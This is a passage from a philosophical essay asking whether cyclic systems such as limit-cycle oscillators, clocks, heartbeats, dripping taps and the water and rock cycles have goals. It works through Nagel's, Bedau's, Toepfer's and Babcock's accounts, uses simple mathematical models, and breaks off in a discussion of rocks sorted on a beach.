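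Being an attractor doesn't guarantee this kind of resilience. A limit cycle attracts the system from nearby states while the rules stay the same, but a disturbance can also change the rules. In the second predator–prey model, the populations recover from an extra release of prey when K is 4. If a drought reduces K to 2, the cycle disappears until the land recovers.

Cool and colleagues object to the energy condition for a different reason. They study *Lenia*, a computer simulation in which each cell of a grid has a value between 0 and 1 and repeatedly updates it according to the values around it. Some patterns hold together as they travel across the grid, and many recover their shape after a disturbance. These patterns meet many of the classical criteria for goal-directedness, but Lenia has no explicit energy variable, so Heylighen's condition excludes them. Cool and colleagues worry that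 it could exclude other systems whose use of energy is unusual or hard to identify.

The objection seems right for simulations. The equation r′ = r(1 − r²) has no energy variable either, and whether its circle is far from equilibrium depends on which physical system, if any, the equation describes. Pointing out that the computer running Lenia uses electricity wouldn't help, because simulating a marble in a bowl uses electricity too. But the objection doesn't include a replacement for the energy condition. Cool and colleagues suggest placing all such systems, including the marble in the bowl, on one scale according to the complexity of their attractors and basins. They haven't constructed the scale, and they leave open whether a general measure of goal-directedness can be based on the shape of a basin alone.

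### An orbit without a timetable

A system pushed off a limit cycle returns to the cycle, but not to the place on it where it would otherwise have been. In the first oscillator, the angle increases at the same rate everywhere, so a push that moves the system half a radian ahead leaves it permanently half a radian ahead of where it would have been. The system's position along the cycle is called its *phase*, and these rules do not correct a shift in phase.

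Even a push directly outward can cause a permanent shift. Suppose the angle changes at the rate θ′ = r² instead of θ′ = 1, so that the system goes round faster when it is farther out. The limit cycle is unchanged, and a turn at radius 1 still takes 6.28 units of time. After a push to radius 1.5, the angle grows faster than it would on the circle, by r² − 1, until the system has returned to the circle. Since r′/r = 1 − r², the total gain is exactly ln 1.5, or about 0.41 radians. The system ends up on its old orbit, but about 6% of a turn ahead of where it would have been without the push.

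A pendulum clock behaves this way. The escapement restores the width of the swing after a knock, but nothing in the clock corrects the hands if someone puts them back an hour. On the attractor view, the clock's goal is to keep its pendulum swinging at a certain width, not to tell the right time, though its owner would presumably say the opposite.

Lenia has a close parallel. Cool and colleagues disturbed four kinds of travelling pattern by placing regions on the grid that gave neighbouring cells no information. When a pattern recovered, it returned to its usual shape but often travelled in a new direction. Cool and colleagues call this *partial equifinality*, since the patterns reach the same result in one respect but not in another. None of the four oscillates, so these attractors aren't limit cycles. But in both cases the attractor is a family of states, and the system can end up at a different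 member after a disturbance.

This freedom can be useful. Three of the four patterns tended to turn away from the blank regions, although nobody had designed them to, and the fourth usually died on reaching one. The patterns made large turns only during slow recoveries in which they became badly distorted, and the places where a disturbance caused these turns were next to places where a disturbance was fatal. A pattern that always recovered its old heading would have gone straight back toward the blank region. So an attractor's failure to restore part of the state isn't necessarily a flaw, though in a clock it usually is.

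An outside signal can restore the phase as well. Suppose the signal's own angle is equal to the time t, and the oscillator speeds up when it is behind the signal and slows down when it is ahead:

θ′ = 1 + k sin(t − θ)

The positive number k measures how strongly the signal affects the oscillator. The gap between the oscillator and the signal, ψ = θ − t, changes at the rate −k sin ψ and shrinks to zero from every starting value except an exact half-turn. The attractor now determines when the oscillator reaches each point on the orbit, so a push along the orbit no longer has a lasting effect.

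Light does something similar for the body's daily, or *circadian*, clock. In constant darkness this clock keeps running with a period of about a day, but it gradually drifts from the time outside. Normally, evening light delays it and early morning light advances it. A traveller who flies from London to New York arrives with a body clock about five hours ahead of local time, and daylight reduces the gap by roughly an hour a day. Without light or some other cue to local time, nothing would close the gap.

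### Looking once per turn

The gap ψ stays constant once the oscillator has caught up with the signal, even though both keep going round. A cycle can therefore look like a fixed point when described with different variables. The mathematician Henri Poincaré developed a general method for this, in which one draws a line across the orbit and records the state only when the system crosses it in a given direction. The rule that leads from each crossing to the next is called a *Poincaré map*.

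For the first oscillator, we can use the line θ = 0. If rₙ is the distance from the centre at one crossing, the distance at the next is:

rₙ₊₁ = 1 / √(1 + (1/rₙ² − 1)e^(−4π))

A system that crosses at 1 crosses there again on the next turn, and one that crosses at 1.5 next crosses at about 1.000001. In the map from one crossing to the next, the limit cycle is an attracting fixed point. Each turn multiplies a small deviation by e^(−4π), or about 0.0000035. Reverdy and Koditschek calculated a corresponding factor of 48% for their patrolling robot, so it also returns to its cycle, but much more slowly.

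For the frictionless oscillator, the map is rₙ₊₁ = rₙ. Every radius is a fixed point and none attracts the system, so the method preserves the difference between a limit cycle and a neutral cycle.

With the Poincaré map, the oldest definition of a goal applies unchanged to a limit cycle. The system is in the same state each time it crosses the line, and it returns to that state after a disturbance. But the line θ = 0 was an arbitrary choice. A line on the opposite side of the circle would have worked just as well and singled out a different state. The ranking came from the person who drew the line, so the argument that nothing in the motion ranks one state of a cycle above the others still stands.

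One can also ignore the angle and describe the system by its distance from the centre. The first oscillator then has a fixed point at r = 1 wherever it is on the circle. Similarly, if one describes a clock's pendulum by the width of its swing, its goal looks like a thermostat's, a single value that the mechanism restores. The choice of variables therefore partly determines whether a cyclic system has one state that stands out, but it doesn't affect whether the system recovers its old orbit. No choice of line will make a frictionless oscillator return to radius 1.

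Recording only the crossings also hides any shift of phase, because the system is always at the same angle when we record it. If we recorded the state at regular times instead, say every 6.28 units, we would see the distance return to 1 while the angle stayed wrong.

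## Is returning to the cycle after a disturbance enough?

Returning to a cycle after a disturbance isn't enough to make the cycle a goal. A pendulum clock recovers its swing after a knock, which makes the swing a candidate for its goal, but a marble in a bowl recovers too, and it passes the tests of plasticity and persistence without having a goal. Bedau calls the search for a condition that would exclude such systems the *equilibrium problem*. Nagel conceded that plasticity and persistence alone would make nearly every process goal-directed, and the concept would then no longer distinguish goal-directed processes from others.

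### Drips and heartbeats

Bedau counts regular cyclic motion, such as the swinging of a frictionless pendulum, as a kind of equilibrium, and says that equilibrium systems are plastic and persistent with respect to their equilibrium. That isn't true of this pendulum's cycle, which is neutral, meaning that the pendulum keeps whatever width of swing a push gives it. It still swings regularly after the push, but it never stopped doing so, so there was nothing to correct. If a push stops the bob at its lowest point, the bob stays there.

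A dripping tap illustrates Bedau's point better. Suppose water seeps into the drop hanging from the spout at 0.05 ml per second. The drop breaks off when it reaches 0.06 ml and leaves 0.01 ml behind, so the tap drips once a second. If someone wipes the spout dry, the next drop takes 1.2 seconds to form, and then the tap drips once a second again. Unlike a stopped clock, the tap even starts by itself from a dry spout. The drip is a limit cycle, and nobody thinks a leaking tap has the goal of dripping.

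The heart's natural pacemaker, a patch of tissue in one of the upper chambers, works in much the same way. The voltage across its cell membranes rises slowly from about −60 to −40 millivolts, the cells fire and set off a heartbeat, and the voltage drops back. If an extra beat from elsewhere in the chamber makes the cells fire early, the voltage usually starts rising again from its lowest level, and the old interval returns. In both systems something builds up to a threshold, discharges and starts again. Most people would still say that the heartbeat has a purpose and the drip has none. A solution to the equilibrium problem should either explain that difference or show that there isn't one.

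### Nagel's independence condition

Nagel's own solution requires the variables that govern a goal-directed system to be independent. Within limits, any value of one must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. Okasha explains that this requirement is meant to exclude processes that simply follow from physical law. In a simple pendulum, the angle determines how hard gravity pulls the bob back, so the two can't vary separately. But Nagel didn't make clear which variables he meant. Bedau examines several readings and some further conditions a defender might add.

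On the weakest reading, a system needs only two independent variables of any kind. Bedau's counterexamples are a pendulum on a rubber band, whose length changes with the temperature, and a pendulum hanging from a balloon, where gravity weakens slightly as the balloon rises. Both have an extra variable but no goal. The same is true of most real pendulums, because air resistance and other factors also vary. Requiring two independent *restoring* forces excludes both of Bedau's pendulums and still admits the regulation of water in the blood, where the kidneys and the muscles each help restore the concentration. But it also admits a pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet, since gravity and magnetism both pull the bob toward the lowest point.

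Perhaps the restoring forces also have to be coordinated, as gravity and magnetism are not. But the kidneys and muscles aren't coordinated either. Each responds directly to the water in the blood and neither responds to the other, so this condition excludes the textbook case of a goal-directed system. (Bedau thinks it also lets in some complicated equilibrium systems, but he argues for that elsewhere.)

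Nagel's text also suggests that whatever disturbs the system must be independent of whatever restores it. This excludes all the pendulums, because a stronger steady wind holds the bob farther to one side and so makes gravity pull it back harder. But the condition also excludes every goal-directed system in working order, because persistence means matching the restoring force to the disturbance.

In response to the philosopher Andrew Woodfield, Nagel revised the condition so that it ignores any match the system itself brings about. His example is the Watt governor, a device with spinning arms that controls the speed of a steam engine. When the governor isn't connected to the engine, its arms can have any spread at any engine speed. The two are linked because of how the machine is built, and no law of nature alone links them.

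Bedau replies that the same is true of the marble, which no longer returns if someone shatters the bowl or slices off its sides. The parallel isn't exact, because the governor and the engine can both keep varying after they are separated, whereas a broken bowl has no restoring force left to vary. But we can repair the example by making the bowl out of soft clay. We can then give it any slope at any point, so the marble's position determines how hard it rolls back only in combination with the bowl's shape.

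The remaining proposal is that the link between disturbance and restoration must not be simple and direct. Bedau responds by describing a contraption in which a steel bob hangs by a rubber band from a balloon, above an electromagnet, and the whole thing hangs from the bob of another pendulum. A generator at a distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the temperature of the rubber band depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The causal route is very indirect, but the contraption no more has a goal than a plain pendulum does.

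Bedau doesn't apply these conditions to a pendulum clock, but we can, taking the width of the swing as the proposed goal.

| Condition | Does the clock meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent variables | Yes | The pull of the driving weight and the length of the pendulum can change separately |
| Two independent restoring forces | Probably | The escapement adds energy and friction removes it, much as the muscles add water to the blood and the kidneys remove it |
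| Coordinated restoring forces | No | Friction and the escapement do not respond to each other |
| Disturbance independent of restoration | No | A harder knock widens the swing and so increases the loss to friction |
| The same, ignoring any match that the system brings about | Yes | Without the escapement, the swing of the pendulum has no effect on the wheel |
| No simple and direct link | Unclear | The link runs through two arms and a toothed wheel, and the condition doesn't specify how much machinery is enough |

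The regulation of water in the blood gets the same results as the clock on these conditions, except that it clearly meets the last one. Someone who uses the conditions to show that a kidney and the organs it works with have a goal therefore has little reason to deny that the clock has one. But each condition that both systems meet is also met by the marble or some pendulum. Bedau concludes that a system's causal workings do not settle whether it is goal-directed. Six failed attempts don't prove that a seventh would fail, but they suggest that adding more machinery is the wrong approach.

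### Goals by degree

One could simply count the marble as goal-directed. Tugby reports that Nagel and others took plasticity and persistence to be matters of degree, which depend on how wide a range of changes a system can compensate for. He credits Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock, among others, with developing this idea more recently, and he wonders why we shouldn't say that the marble is just less goal-directed than a homing missile. In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, McShea and Babcock (2024) challenge the habit of dividing systems into living ones that have goals and nonliving ones that don't.

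The graded view answers Nagel's worry that the concept would distinguish nothing, since we can still distinguish more goal-directed systems from less goal-directed ones. It also handles cycles well. A frictionless pendulum scores zero with respect to any particular orbit. The tap scores above zero, and the heart scores higher still because it has a backup, which the tap lacks. If the heart's pacemaker fails, tissue lower down usually takes over at about 40 to 60 beats a minute, with roughly the same result.

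The ranges are hard to compare. A tap drips at 5 °C as well as at 40 °C, while a human heart stops long before it cools to 5 °C. But the heart also recovers from disturbances that have no counterpart in a tap. There may be no fact about which range is wider overall, and Tugby grants that requiring a specific number of changes would seem arbitrary. A deeper bowl also lets the marble recover from harder knocks, but it's odd to conclude that the marble now has more of a goal. Okasha points out that people often pursue a goal briefly and then change their minds or give up, so somebody who sincerely wants to learn the piano but stops after a week might rank below the tap.

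Bedau also objects that if every equilibrium system is goal-directed, a defective system is directed toward the wrong goal. A cyclic example is *atrial flutter*, a heart disorder in which an electrical wave circles an upper chamber, typically about 300 times a minute, and keeps setting itself off again. A small disturbance may only shift its timing, and doctors sometimes need an electric shock to stop it. On the graded view, flutter would be a goal of that heart, perhaps to a considerable degree. A supporter of this view can accept that and add that the goal is bad for the patient, but then goal-directedness does not distinguish a heart that is doing its job from one that is failing.

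### Convergence without a representation

A more demanding causal account might do better. Some philosophers distinguish *explicit* goal-directedness, in which the system represents its goal, from *implicit* goal-directedness, which depends only on causes. Roughly, a system is implicitly directed at a result if its behaviour converges on that result across a range of conditions. An example that goes back to the theorist Gerd Sommerhoff compares a real chicken pecking at grain with a fake one that makes the same movements. A single peck may look identical in both, but if someone moves the grain, only the real chicken's beak follows it.

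This idea doesn't require the result to be a state of rest, so it can include limit cycles, though not neutral cycles. The pacemaker therefore qualifies as goal-directed, but so does the tap, unless the account adds something like Nagel's independence condition.

Under one version of that condition, a similar system must be able to respond differently to the same circumstances, as a peculiar chicken would if it always pecked to the left of the grain. Hearts meet this condition because a similar heart can respond differently to exercise. When someone starts to run, nerve signals normally speed up the pacemaker within seconds, but a newly transplanted heart, whose nerves the surgeons have cut, beats steadily and speeds up later. An ordinary tap does not meet the condition, since more water just produces more drops.

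However, a tap could pass this test too. Suppose its washer is so soft that higher water pressure narrows the gap and keeps the drip close to once a second, where a harder washer would let the drip speed up. Manufacturers of garden irrigation equipment use soft discs to get this effect on purpose, but a worn washer might produce it by accident. A defender of the causal account can coherently say that this leak is implicitly directed at one drip per second. The account would then be a decent definition of regulation, but it would still leave out whatever makes people think that a heartbeat is *for* something.

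### Is the cycle good for anything?

Bedau thinks the marble has no goal because its behaviour lacks value. A woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker, whereas water running downhill need not benefit anything. To test the idea, he imagines a creature whose organ of balance is a marble-like object in a bowl-like one. The creature keeps its balance as long as the marble stays at the bottom. The marble rolls as it did before, but now it has a function and belongs to a goal-directed system. Bedau attributes this difference to the benefit rather than to the creature's complexity, because a complex solar system could also contain a simple equilibrium system without either having a goal.

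On his account, something can be good only for a thing that has its own interests, independent of what anyone else wants. Water is good for a plant because it helps the plant flourish. The vortex in a draining bath also needs a constant supply of water, but the water isn't good for the vortex, because a vortex can't be better or worse off.

This separates cycles that the causal accounts did not distinguish. A regular heartbeat keeps an animal alive, but flutter does not help it, and the drip from a leaking tap usually benefits nobody. A hospital drip is the cyclic counterpart to the marble organ. Many hospital drips release about 0.05 ml per drop, so one running at 60 drops a minute repeats the tap's cycle almost exactly, but it supplies a patient with fluid. An ordinary clock also passes, because people use it to tell the time.

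But Bedau claims only that the marble becomes at least *part* of a goal-directed system, and a part of such a system need not have a goal of its own. Tugby's examples are coat pegs and fridge magnets, which serve people's goals but have none themselves. The same could be true of the pacemaker. Okasha, explaining Mayr's view, describes the heart as an "executive organ" of blood circulation, which is the process that has the goal. So the value of a heartbeat may show that it serves a goal without showing that the heartbeat is itself a goal.

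We also can't tell from a benefit *which* result is the goal. The philosopher Larry Wright discussed freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water in a daily cycle. Their depth changes, but he took their goal to be a roughly constant level of light, which one could check with artificial lamps. Wright thought the function of the movement was to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha corrects the biology and suggests that the advantage is more likely something like avoiding predators. On either account, the benefit is different from the constant light that Wright took to be the goal.

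Bedau claims only that value is a necessary condition for having a goal, and a footnote weakens even that. There he allows that it may be enough for a suitable person to have believed or intended that the behaviour would be of value. A useless machine can then have a goal if its inventor believed it would be useful. He also admits that his answer may mean giving up the attempt to define goals in purely descriptive terms, which was much of the appeal of the systems approach. He responds that the value in question is not moral. We can find out whether water makes a plant healthier by studying plants.

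### Can a cycle go wrong?

Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mistakes in action* that goal-directed activities in living things have in common the possibility of error. A marble, by contrast, cannot roll back too early or to the wrong place. Goal-directed activities must be reliable (done repeatedly), accurate (done in the right manner for the circumstances), timely (neither too soon nor too late) and effective (successful). Hill and colleagues add these standards to Nagel's formula, in which a function contributes to a system's goal.

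Their main example is blood clotting. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, detect an injury only indirectly, by responding to a short repeated sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein that a damaged blood vessel exposes. Hill and colleagues call this sequence a *marker* for the injury. Clotting can go wrong because the marker can be present without the injury. For example, the marker on a fatty plaque can start a clot where there is no wound, and the clot may block the artery.

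These standards suit cycles fairly well, because they can apply to each repetition and don't require a final state. A heartbeat can come too early or too late, and a steady pulse can be too slow for an animal that is running away. Flutter then counts as a mistake, not a new goal. Hill and colleagues treat autoimmune disease similarly. The philosophers Mohan Matthen and Edwin Levy had objected that, when the immune system attacks the body, Nagel must say that destroying the body is its goal. Hill and colleagues reply that the goal is still to destroy an infection. The attack is misdirected because some of the body's own cells carry markers that the immune system can't distinguish from those of an infection.

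They define actions as behaviour directed toward things in a system's environment, and they don't discuss heartbeats. The pacemaker fits this definition only if the rest of the body counts as its environment. That seems a fair extension, since they already apply their account to subsystems such as clotting.

A leaking tap has no correct rhythm, so no drop comes too early or too late. A plumber might call every drop a mistake because taps should hold water back, but that standard doesn't concern the timing of the drops. A hospital drip, by contrast, can run too fast or too slow for the patient.

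Something can be wrong without having a goal, though. A calendar with a misprint is wrong and has no goal. A slow clock is wrong too, but only by its owner's standard. Hill and colleagues can dismiss the calendar because it doesn't act, and they offer their account only for living things. Anyone extending it to clocks would need a reason to say that a clock acts.

If a heartbeat counts as late because it fails to serve the heart's goal, we have to know the goal before we can recognise the mistake. Hill and colleagues start by assuming that organisms have survival goals, such as getting enough food and avoiding predators, rather than trying to derive goals from mistakes. They say they know of no argument against this assumption. It is reasonable for a biologist studying clotting, but less helpful for deciding whether a cyclic system has a goal at all.

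Tugby describes the philosopher Christopher Boorse's statistical standard. A diseased heart that doesn't beat is defective and a wooden spoon that doesn't beat is not, because hearts typically beat, which helps their owners survive. If a pandemic stopped most hearts, Boorse would also count the hearts of earlier times, though he can't say exactly how far back to go. But he defines a function as a contribution to a goal, so his standard presupposes goals and can't be used to define them.

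Okasha suspects that the search for an objective standard may be misguided. The processes that philosophers call goal-directed vary widely, and perhaps all they share is that they prompt us to imagine an agent with an aim. In that case, the contrast between the tap and the pacemaker would reflect our own psychology. But at least one difference between them doesn't depend on our reactions. The pacemaker's cells need the blood that the heart pumps, so they die if the beating stops for long, while a tap lasts just as long if it never drips. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, base the norms that make error possible on the way a living system maintains itself.

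## Are the water cycle and the rock cycle systems, and do they have goals?

The water cycle seems to contain a loop similar to the heart's, in which the pacemaker cells need the blood that the heart pumps. The sun evaporates water from the seas and the land, the vapour condenses into clouds, and rain returns the water to where it can evaporate again. The rock cycle is slower and less orderly. Magma cools into rock such as granite, weather breaks the granite into sand and mud, the mud hardens into shale, heat and pressure turn the shale into slate, and some of the slate eventually melts. A rock can skip stages, and some rocks in northern Canada are about four billion years old.

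In both cycles, matter circulates while the amount at each stage may stay the same, so they could have an ordinary goal state. Philosophers disagree about whether they have goals. Tugby thinks that both "might well be goal-directed systems". The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky and his co-authors held that purposefulness does not exist in nonliving nature, and that it would make no sense to talk of the purposiveness of mountains. Babcock (2023), in *Teleology and function in non-living nature*, cites this as perhaps the clearest statement of the view he opposes.

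### What makes something a system?

The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy, who founded general system theory, defined a system as a set of interrelated elements. By that definition both cycles are systems, and so is a landslide, because what happens at one stage affects what happens at the next. In *Thinking in Systems*, the environmental scientist Donella Meadows also requires a system to have a function or purpose. If the water cycle has neither, it isn't a system in her sense, however closely its stages depend on one another.

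The argument that the water cycle has a purpose, because it is a system and every system has a purpose, can seem sound because it mixes two definitions of "system". The water cycle is obviously a system on Bertalanffy's definition, and every system has a purpose by definition on Meadows's, but neither definition supports both premises. Someone who doubts that the water cycle has a purpose should also doubt that it is a system in Meadows's sense.

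Meadows suggested inferring a system's purpose from watching how it behaves for a while. She also thought that an important function of almost every system is to keep itself going. The water cycle keeps going, but so does a dripping tap, so persistence alone doesn't establish a purpose. Her method works well for a firm or a fishery, where people have purposes to discover, but less well for deciding whether a system has a purpose at all.

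### Rain, sunshine and the heart

In *Teleology and its constitutive role for biology*, the philosopher of biology Georg Toepfer (2012) gives a better reason for tying systems to purposes. An organism keeps its identity while its matter and form both change. He argues that what stays constant is a pattern in which the parts depend on one another. To describe this pattern, a biologist has to separate the heart's pumping, which matters to the other organs, from the noise it makes. On this view, working out what the parts are for is the same task as working out what belongs to the organism.

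Toepfer (2004), in *Zweckbegriff und Organismus*, had already applied this way of thinking to the water cycle. He contrasts rain with sunshine. Rain is part of a loop because it helps to produce later rain, by way of rivers, seas, vapour and clouds. Sunshine is only a resource for that loop, since it does not help to produce more sunshine. The heart is also part of a loop, because its beating keeps the muscles working, the muscles get food, and the food keeps the heart beating. Toepfer concludes that one can ascribe a function to each stage of the water cycle, and he quotes the eighteenth-century physicist Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, who wrote that the air becomes an organ for producing rain. He even holds that nobody could form the concept of the water cycle without judging its stages in this way.

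That last claim seems too strong. His argument about organisms depends on their replacing their matter, so that one can't pick out an organism by following a particular batch of atoms. But one can more or less pick out the water cycle by following the water. A hydrologist who does this, for example by measuring isotopes, will find the stages without asking what any of them is for.

The stages of the water cycle also depend only loosely on one another. If all rain vanished before it reached the ground, the oceans could still supply vapour at today's rate for more than 2,500 years. By contrast, muscles fail within minutes if the heart stops.

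Toepfer offers an explanation for why people seldom talk about the function of rain. Toepfer (2013), in *Coming to Terms with Holism*, distinguishes three relations between the parts of a whole. In *interaction*, the parts affect one another. In *interdependence*, each part also needs the others in order to exist. In *interdetermination*, we identify each part by its effect on the others. We identify a heart this way, as an organ rather than a throbbing lump, but not rain, which would still be rain if it came from outer space, as sunlight does. The 2004 book traces this difference to the size of the loops. The loop inside an animal is small and easy to follow, whereas the loop of water spans the globe and was found only through scientific research. So in Toepfer's view, it is partly an accident that we describe organisms in terms of functions but not the water cycle.

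We can test this explanation with a sealed jar with some water in it on a sunny windowsill. The water evaporates, condenses on the cooler side of the glass and runs back down, and anyone can see the whole loop at once. Yet hardly anybody would say that the droplets have the function of refilling the puddle. Size may partly explain our reluctance to attribute functions to such cycles, but it can't be the main reason.

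The philosopher Elmar Holenstein gave a different reason, which is that parts have functions only if the whole has a goal. On this view, organisms aim to survive and reproduce, but the water cycle has no goal, so rain has no function. Toepfer replies that biologists say an earthworm has a function in a meadow, although the meadow has no goal. He concedes in a footnote that one could instead stop talking about functions in ecosystems.

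If Toepfer's reply works, one can accept that rain has a function and still deny that the water cycle has a goal. Tugby can't, because he argues that functions ultimately depend on goals. For him, the bimetallic strip in a thermostat has the function of gauging temperature because the thermostat is a goal-directed system, so rain could have a function in the water cycle only if the cycle were goal-directed too.

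Reproduction is another problem for Toepfer's loop. Having offspring does nothing to sustain the parent and may even kill it, so reproduction falls outside the loop. Yet in evolutionary biology, reproduction is the end that all other functions serve. Toepfer calls this the paradox of biology. One of his answers is to treat the whole life cycle as the loop, so that an egg is a means of producing a hen and a hen is a means of producing eggs. But the hen at the end is a different hen of the same type, so the part acts back on itself only in a rather loose sense.

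### A model with two reservoirs

Whether the water cycle has a goal state depends partly on how it responds to disturbances, and a very simple model gives a first answer. The atmosphere holds about 13,000 cubic kilometres of water, nearly all of it vapour, and about 500,000 cubic kilometres fall as rain and snow each year. Estimates differ by a few per cent. Dividing the first number by the second gives the average time that water spends in the air, called the *residence time*, of about 9.5 days.

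Let A be the amount of water in the atmosphere and S the amount everywhere else, in oceans, ice, lakes and the ground. Suppose that evaporation runs at a constant rate E, and that rainfall is proportional to the amount of water in the air. With τ as the residence time, the rules are:

A′ = E − A/τ

S′ = A/τ − E

A stops changing when it equals Eτ, which is 13,000 cubic kilometres. Now suppose that a burst of evaporation puts an extra 1,000 cubic kilometres into the air. More vapour means more rain, and the excess shrinks in proportion to e^(−t/τ):

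| Days since the burst | Extra water still in the air (km³) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 591 |
| 10 | 349 |
| 20 | 122 |
| 30 | 42 |

A shortage of 1,000 cubic kilometres would disappear at the same pace. The state therefore has an attracting fixed point, to which the amounts return as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. Meanwhile, about 1,370 cubic kilometres rise into the air each day and the same amount falls. S is about 1.4 billion cubic kilometres, so an average molecule spends about 2,800 years on or under the surface for every 9.5 days in the air.

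The model can't oscillate. The total amount of water never changes, so A determines S, and for each value of A the rules give only one direction of change. To oscillate, A would have to rise through a value and later fall through the same value, which the rules don't allow. The real atmosphere does have a modest yearly rhythm, because evaporation and temperature change with the seasons. If we let E rise and fall over the year, A does the same about nine days later. But this rhythm is caused by the Earth's orbit around the sun, not by the water cycle itself.

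So the model is plastic and persistent with respect to 13,000 cubic kilometres. Toepfer discusses a proposal by an der Heiden, Roth and Schwegler to count something as an organism only if it is organised and also maintains itself against outside disturbances. They meant to exclude things like convection cells and chemical mixtures that switch back and forth between two colours. But the model recovers from disturbances too, so requiring recovery seems too weak a condition to exclude the water cycle. Toepfer treats the choice between the broader and narrower uses of "organism" as mostly a matter of terminology.

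A better test is to change the conditions instead of the amount. If stronger sunlight raises E by 10%, the vapour rises to 14,300 cubic kilometres and stays there. A leaking bucket under a running tap behaves the same way. An extra jugful drains away, but if someone opens the tap further, the water settles at a higher level. A thermostat, by contrast, runs the heater for longer when the weather turns colder, and the room stays within its band. Kidneys likewise keep the water content of the blood roughly constant when someone starts to drink more every day.

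Thermostats and kidneys can compensate, within limits, for lasting changes, but the water cycle recovers only from one-off disturbances. For example, each degree of warming lets the air hold about 7% more vapour, and the amount of vapour rises roughly in step instead of returning to its earlier level. Someone who treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree could still call the water cycle slightly goal-directed with respect to its vapour. But people who argue that the cycle has a goal mostly have something else in mind.

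### Roles and powers

The philosopher David Oderberg argues in the chapter "Teleology: Inorganic and Organic" that nonliving nature has purposes. Feser (2016), in *Oderberg on final causes*, recommends the chapter, and a reader's comment on that blog post quotes some of the argument. Oderberg starts from causation without referring to ends or means, then sets aside ordinary sequences of causes and effects to consider systematic processes. For anything recognisable as the water cycle or the rock cycle to occur, certain kinds of thing have to play certain kinds of role. Evaporation, for example, has to put water into the air. Oderberg regards such roles as a thin sort of functionality, and he expects nature to show a gradation from there to the rich purposive behaviour of living things.

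On this argument, the goal the roles serve seems to be the occurrence of the cycle itself, not any particular amount of water. This avoids the problem with the leaking bucket, because the cycle still takes place if the sun grows stronger and the amount of vapour rises to a new level.

But a landslide also needs loose soil, a slope and usually heavy rain to play certain roles, and nobody thinks that sliding is the soil's function. Oderberg can answer that a landslide isn't a systematic process, but then his argument depends on the word "systematic", and he needs to define a system without already including a purpose. Toepfer's loop is probably the best candidate for that definition. It would exclude landslides, since the debris at the bottom of the hill does nothing to prepare the next one.

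The reader who quoted Oderberg also remarked that the water cycle doesn't know a right way of doing a water cycle from a wrong one. Knowledge is too strong a requirement, since a pacemaker doesn't know anything either, but the remark points to a real difference. A heartbeat can come too late for the animal, whereas a drought is bad for farmers and crops but isn't a mistake in the water cycle. If so, "thin" is the right word for the roles Oderberg describes, because they are functions that nothing can fail to perform properly.

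Tugby argues that powers can ground many cases of goal-directedness, and that the resulting goals are real features of the world which we can't reduce to talk of mechanisms. A *power* is a disposition, such as the solubility of salt, which the salt has even if it never gets wet. According to Charlotte Witt, Aristotle thought that a dormant power is directed toward its own activity. Many recent philosophers of science accept powers without accepting the rest of Aristotle's physics. They point out, for example, that physicists often define mass by what it disposes a body to do, namely attract other bodies and resist acceleration. Grounding goals in powers also explains how something can be directed at a result that never occurs, without any influence from the future.

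It is less clear how powers would give the whole water cycle a goal. Liquid water has the power to evaporate and vapour has the power to condense, so each stage is directed at the next, but none of these powers is directed at completing the cycle. Water in an open dish has the same power to evaporate as water in the sea, and may never return to the dish. Anyone who uses these powers to argue that the cycle has a goal must say what the goal is and explain how it arises from several powers, each directed at its own activity. Tugby names no goal when he introduces the two cycles, and says only that they "might well" be goal-directed.

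### Field theory

Babcock is more confident that goals exist outside living things. He relies on *field theory*, which the biologist Daniel McShea proposed in 2012 and later developed with Babcock and others. Its main example is a bacterium that swims toward food, which gives off a chemical that is more concentrated nearby. The bacterium is plastic because it makes its way toward the food from wherever it starts within this gradient, and persistent because it resumes if something knocks it off course. If the gradient disappears, the bacterium stops seeking the food. McShea and Babcock infer that the direction comes from the gradient, a large external *field* that surrounds the bacterium and guides it.

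On this account, the guided thing need not be alive. The gravitational field and the curve of a bowl together bring a ball to the lowest point from any start inside the rim. Nagel tried to exclude such cases, but Babcock accepts them as goal-directed to a low degree. A falling rock ranks even lower because it can hardly stray from its path.

Babcock also explains why the ball seems to us to have no goal: we understand gravity so well that the ball's behaviour doesn't surprise us. Nagel granted that people before Newton might well have counted a pendulum as goal-directed. Babcock then imagines that biologists discover a law that predicts the movements of microbes almost perfectly. Microbes would then surprise us as little as falling rocks do, but they would seek food exactly as before, so it would be odd to conclude that they had never been goal-directed. This is a good reply to anyone who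 thinks that explaining a behaviour by laws of nature removes its goal. It doesn't show that the ball has a goal, because we could be wrong to deny that the microbe has one and still be right about the ball.

Babcock bases his argument about hurricanes and water cycles on how hurricanes behave. They tend to form over the eastern Atlantic where warm, moist air rises, to move northwest toward North America, and to spin counterclockwise in the northern hemisphere. He takes these regularities as evidence of plasticity and persistence, and hence of some degree of goal-directedness. The spin is better evidence than the track because it is fairly robust. A storm that strays a few hundred kilometres may meet different winds and end up in the middle of the ocean instead of on the coast of Florida. McShea defines persistence as a tendency to return to the *same* trajectory after a disturbance, which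 storms don't reliably do.

We can apply field theory to the water cycle by following a drop. Gravity directs rain downhill from wherever it lands, and if a fallen tree blocks the stream, the water takes another way down. The goal of this stage is low ground, usually the sea. Then the sun's heat turns the water into vapour, and rising air carries it up. On this reading the drop has two goals in turn, like the robot that patrolled between two places. But the robot's controller made the second place more urgent as the robot approached the first, and nothing in a raindrop does this. One field replaces another in directing the drop, and neither directs it toward completing the circuit. Field theory therefore gives more support to the claim that each stage has a small goal than to the claim that the whole cycle has one.

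### Sorting rocks on a beach

Babcock's longest example concerns rocks and connects goals with natural selection. On a standard view, an effect of a trait is its function if past selection favoured the trait because of that effect. The philosopher Justin Garson extended this view to some kinds of selection without reproduction. Critics replied that waves on a beach grind soft rocks away faster than hard ones, which looks like selection for hardness. On Garson's view, being hard would be a function of the rocks.

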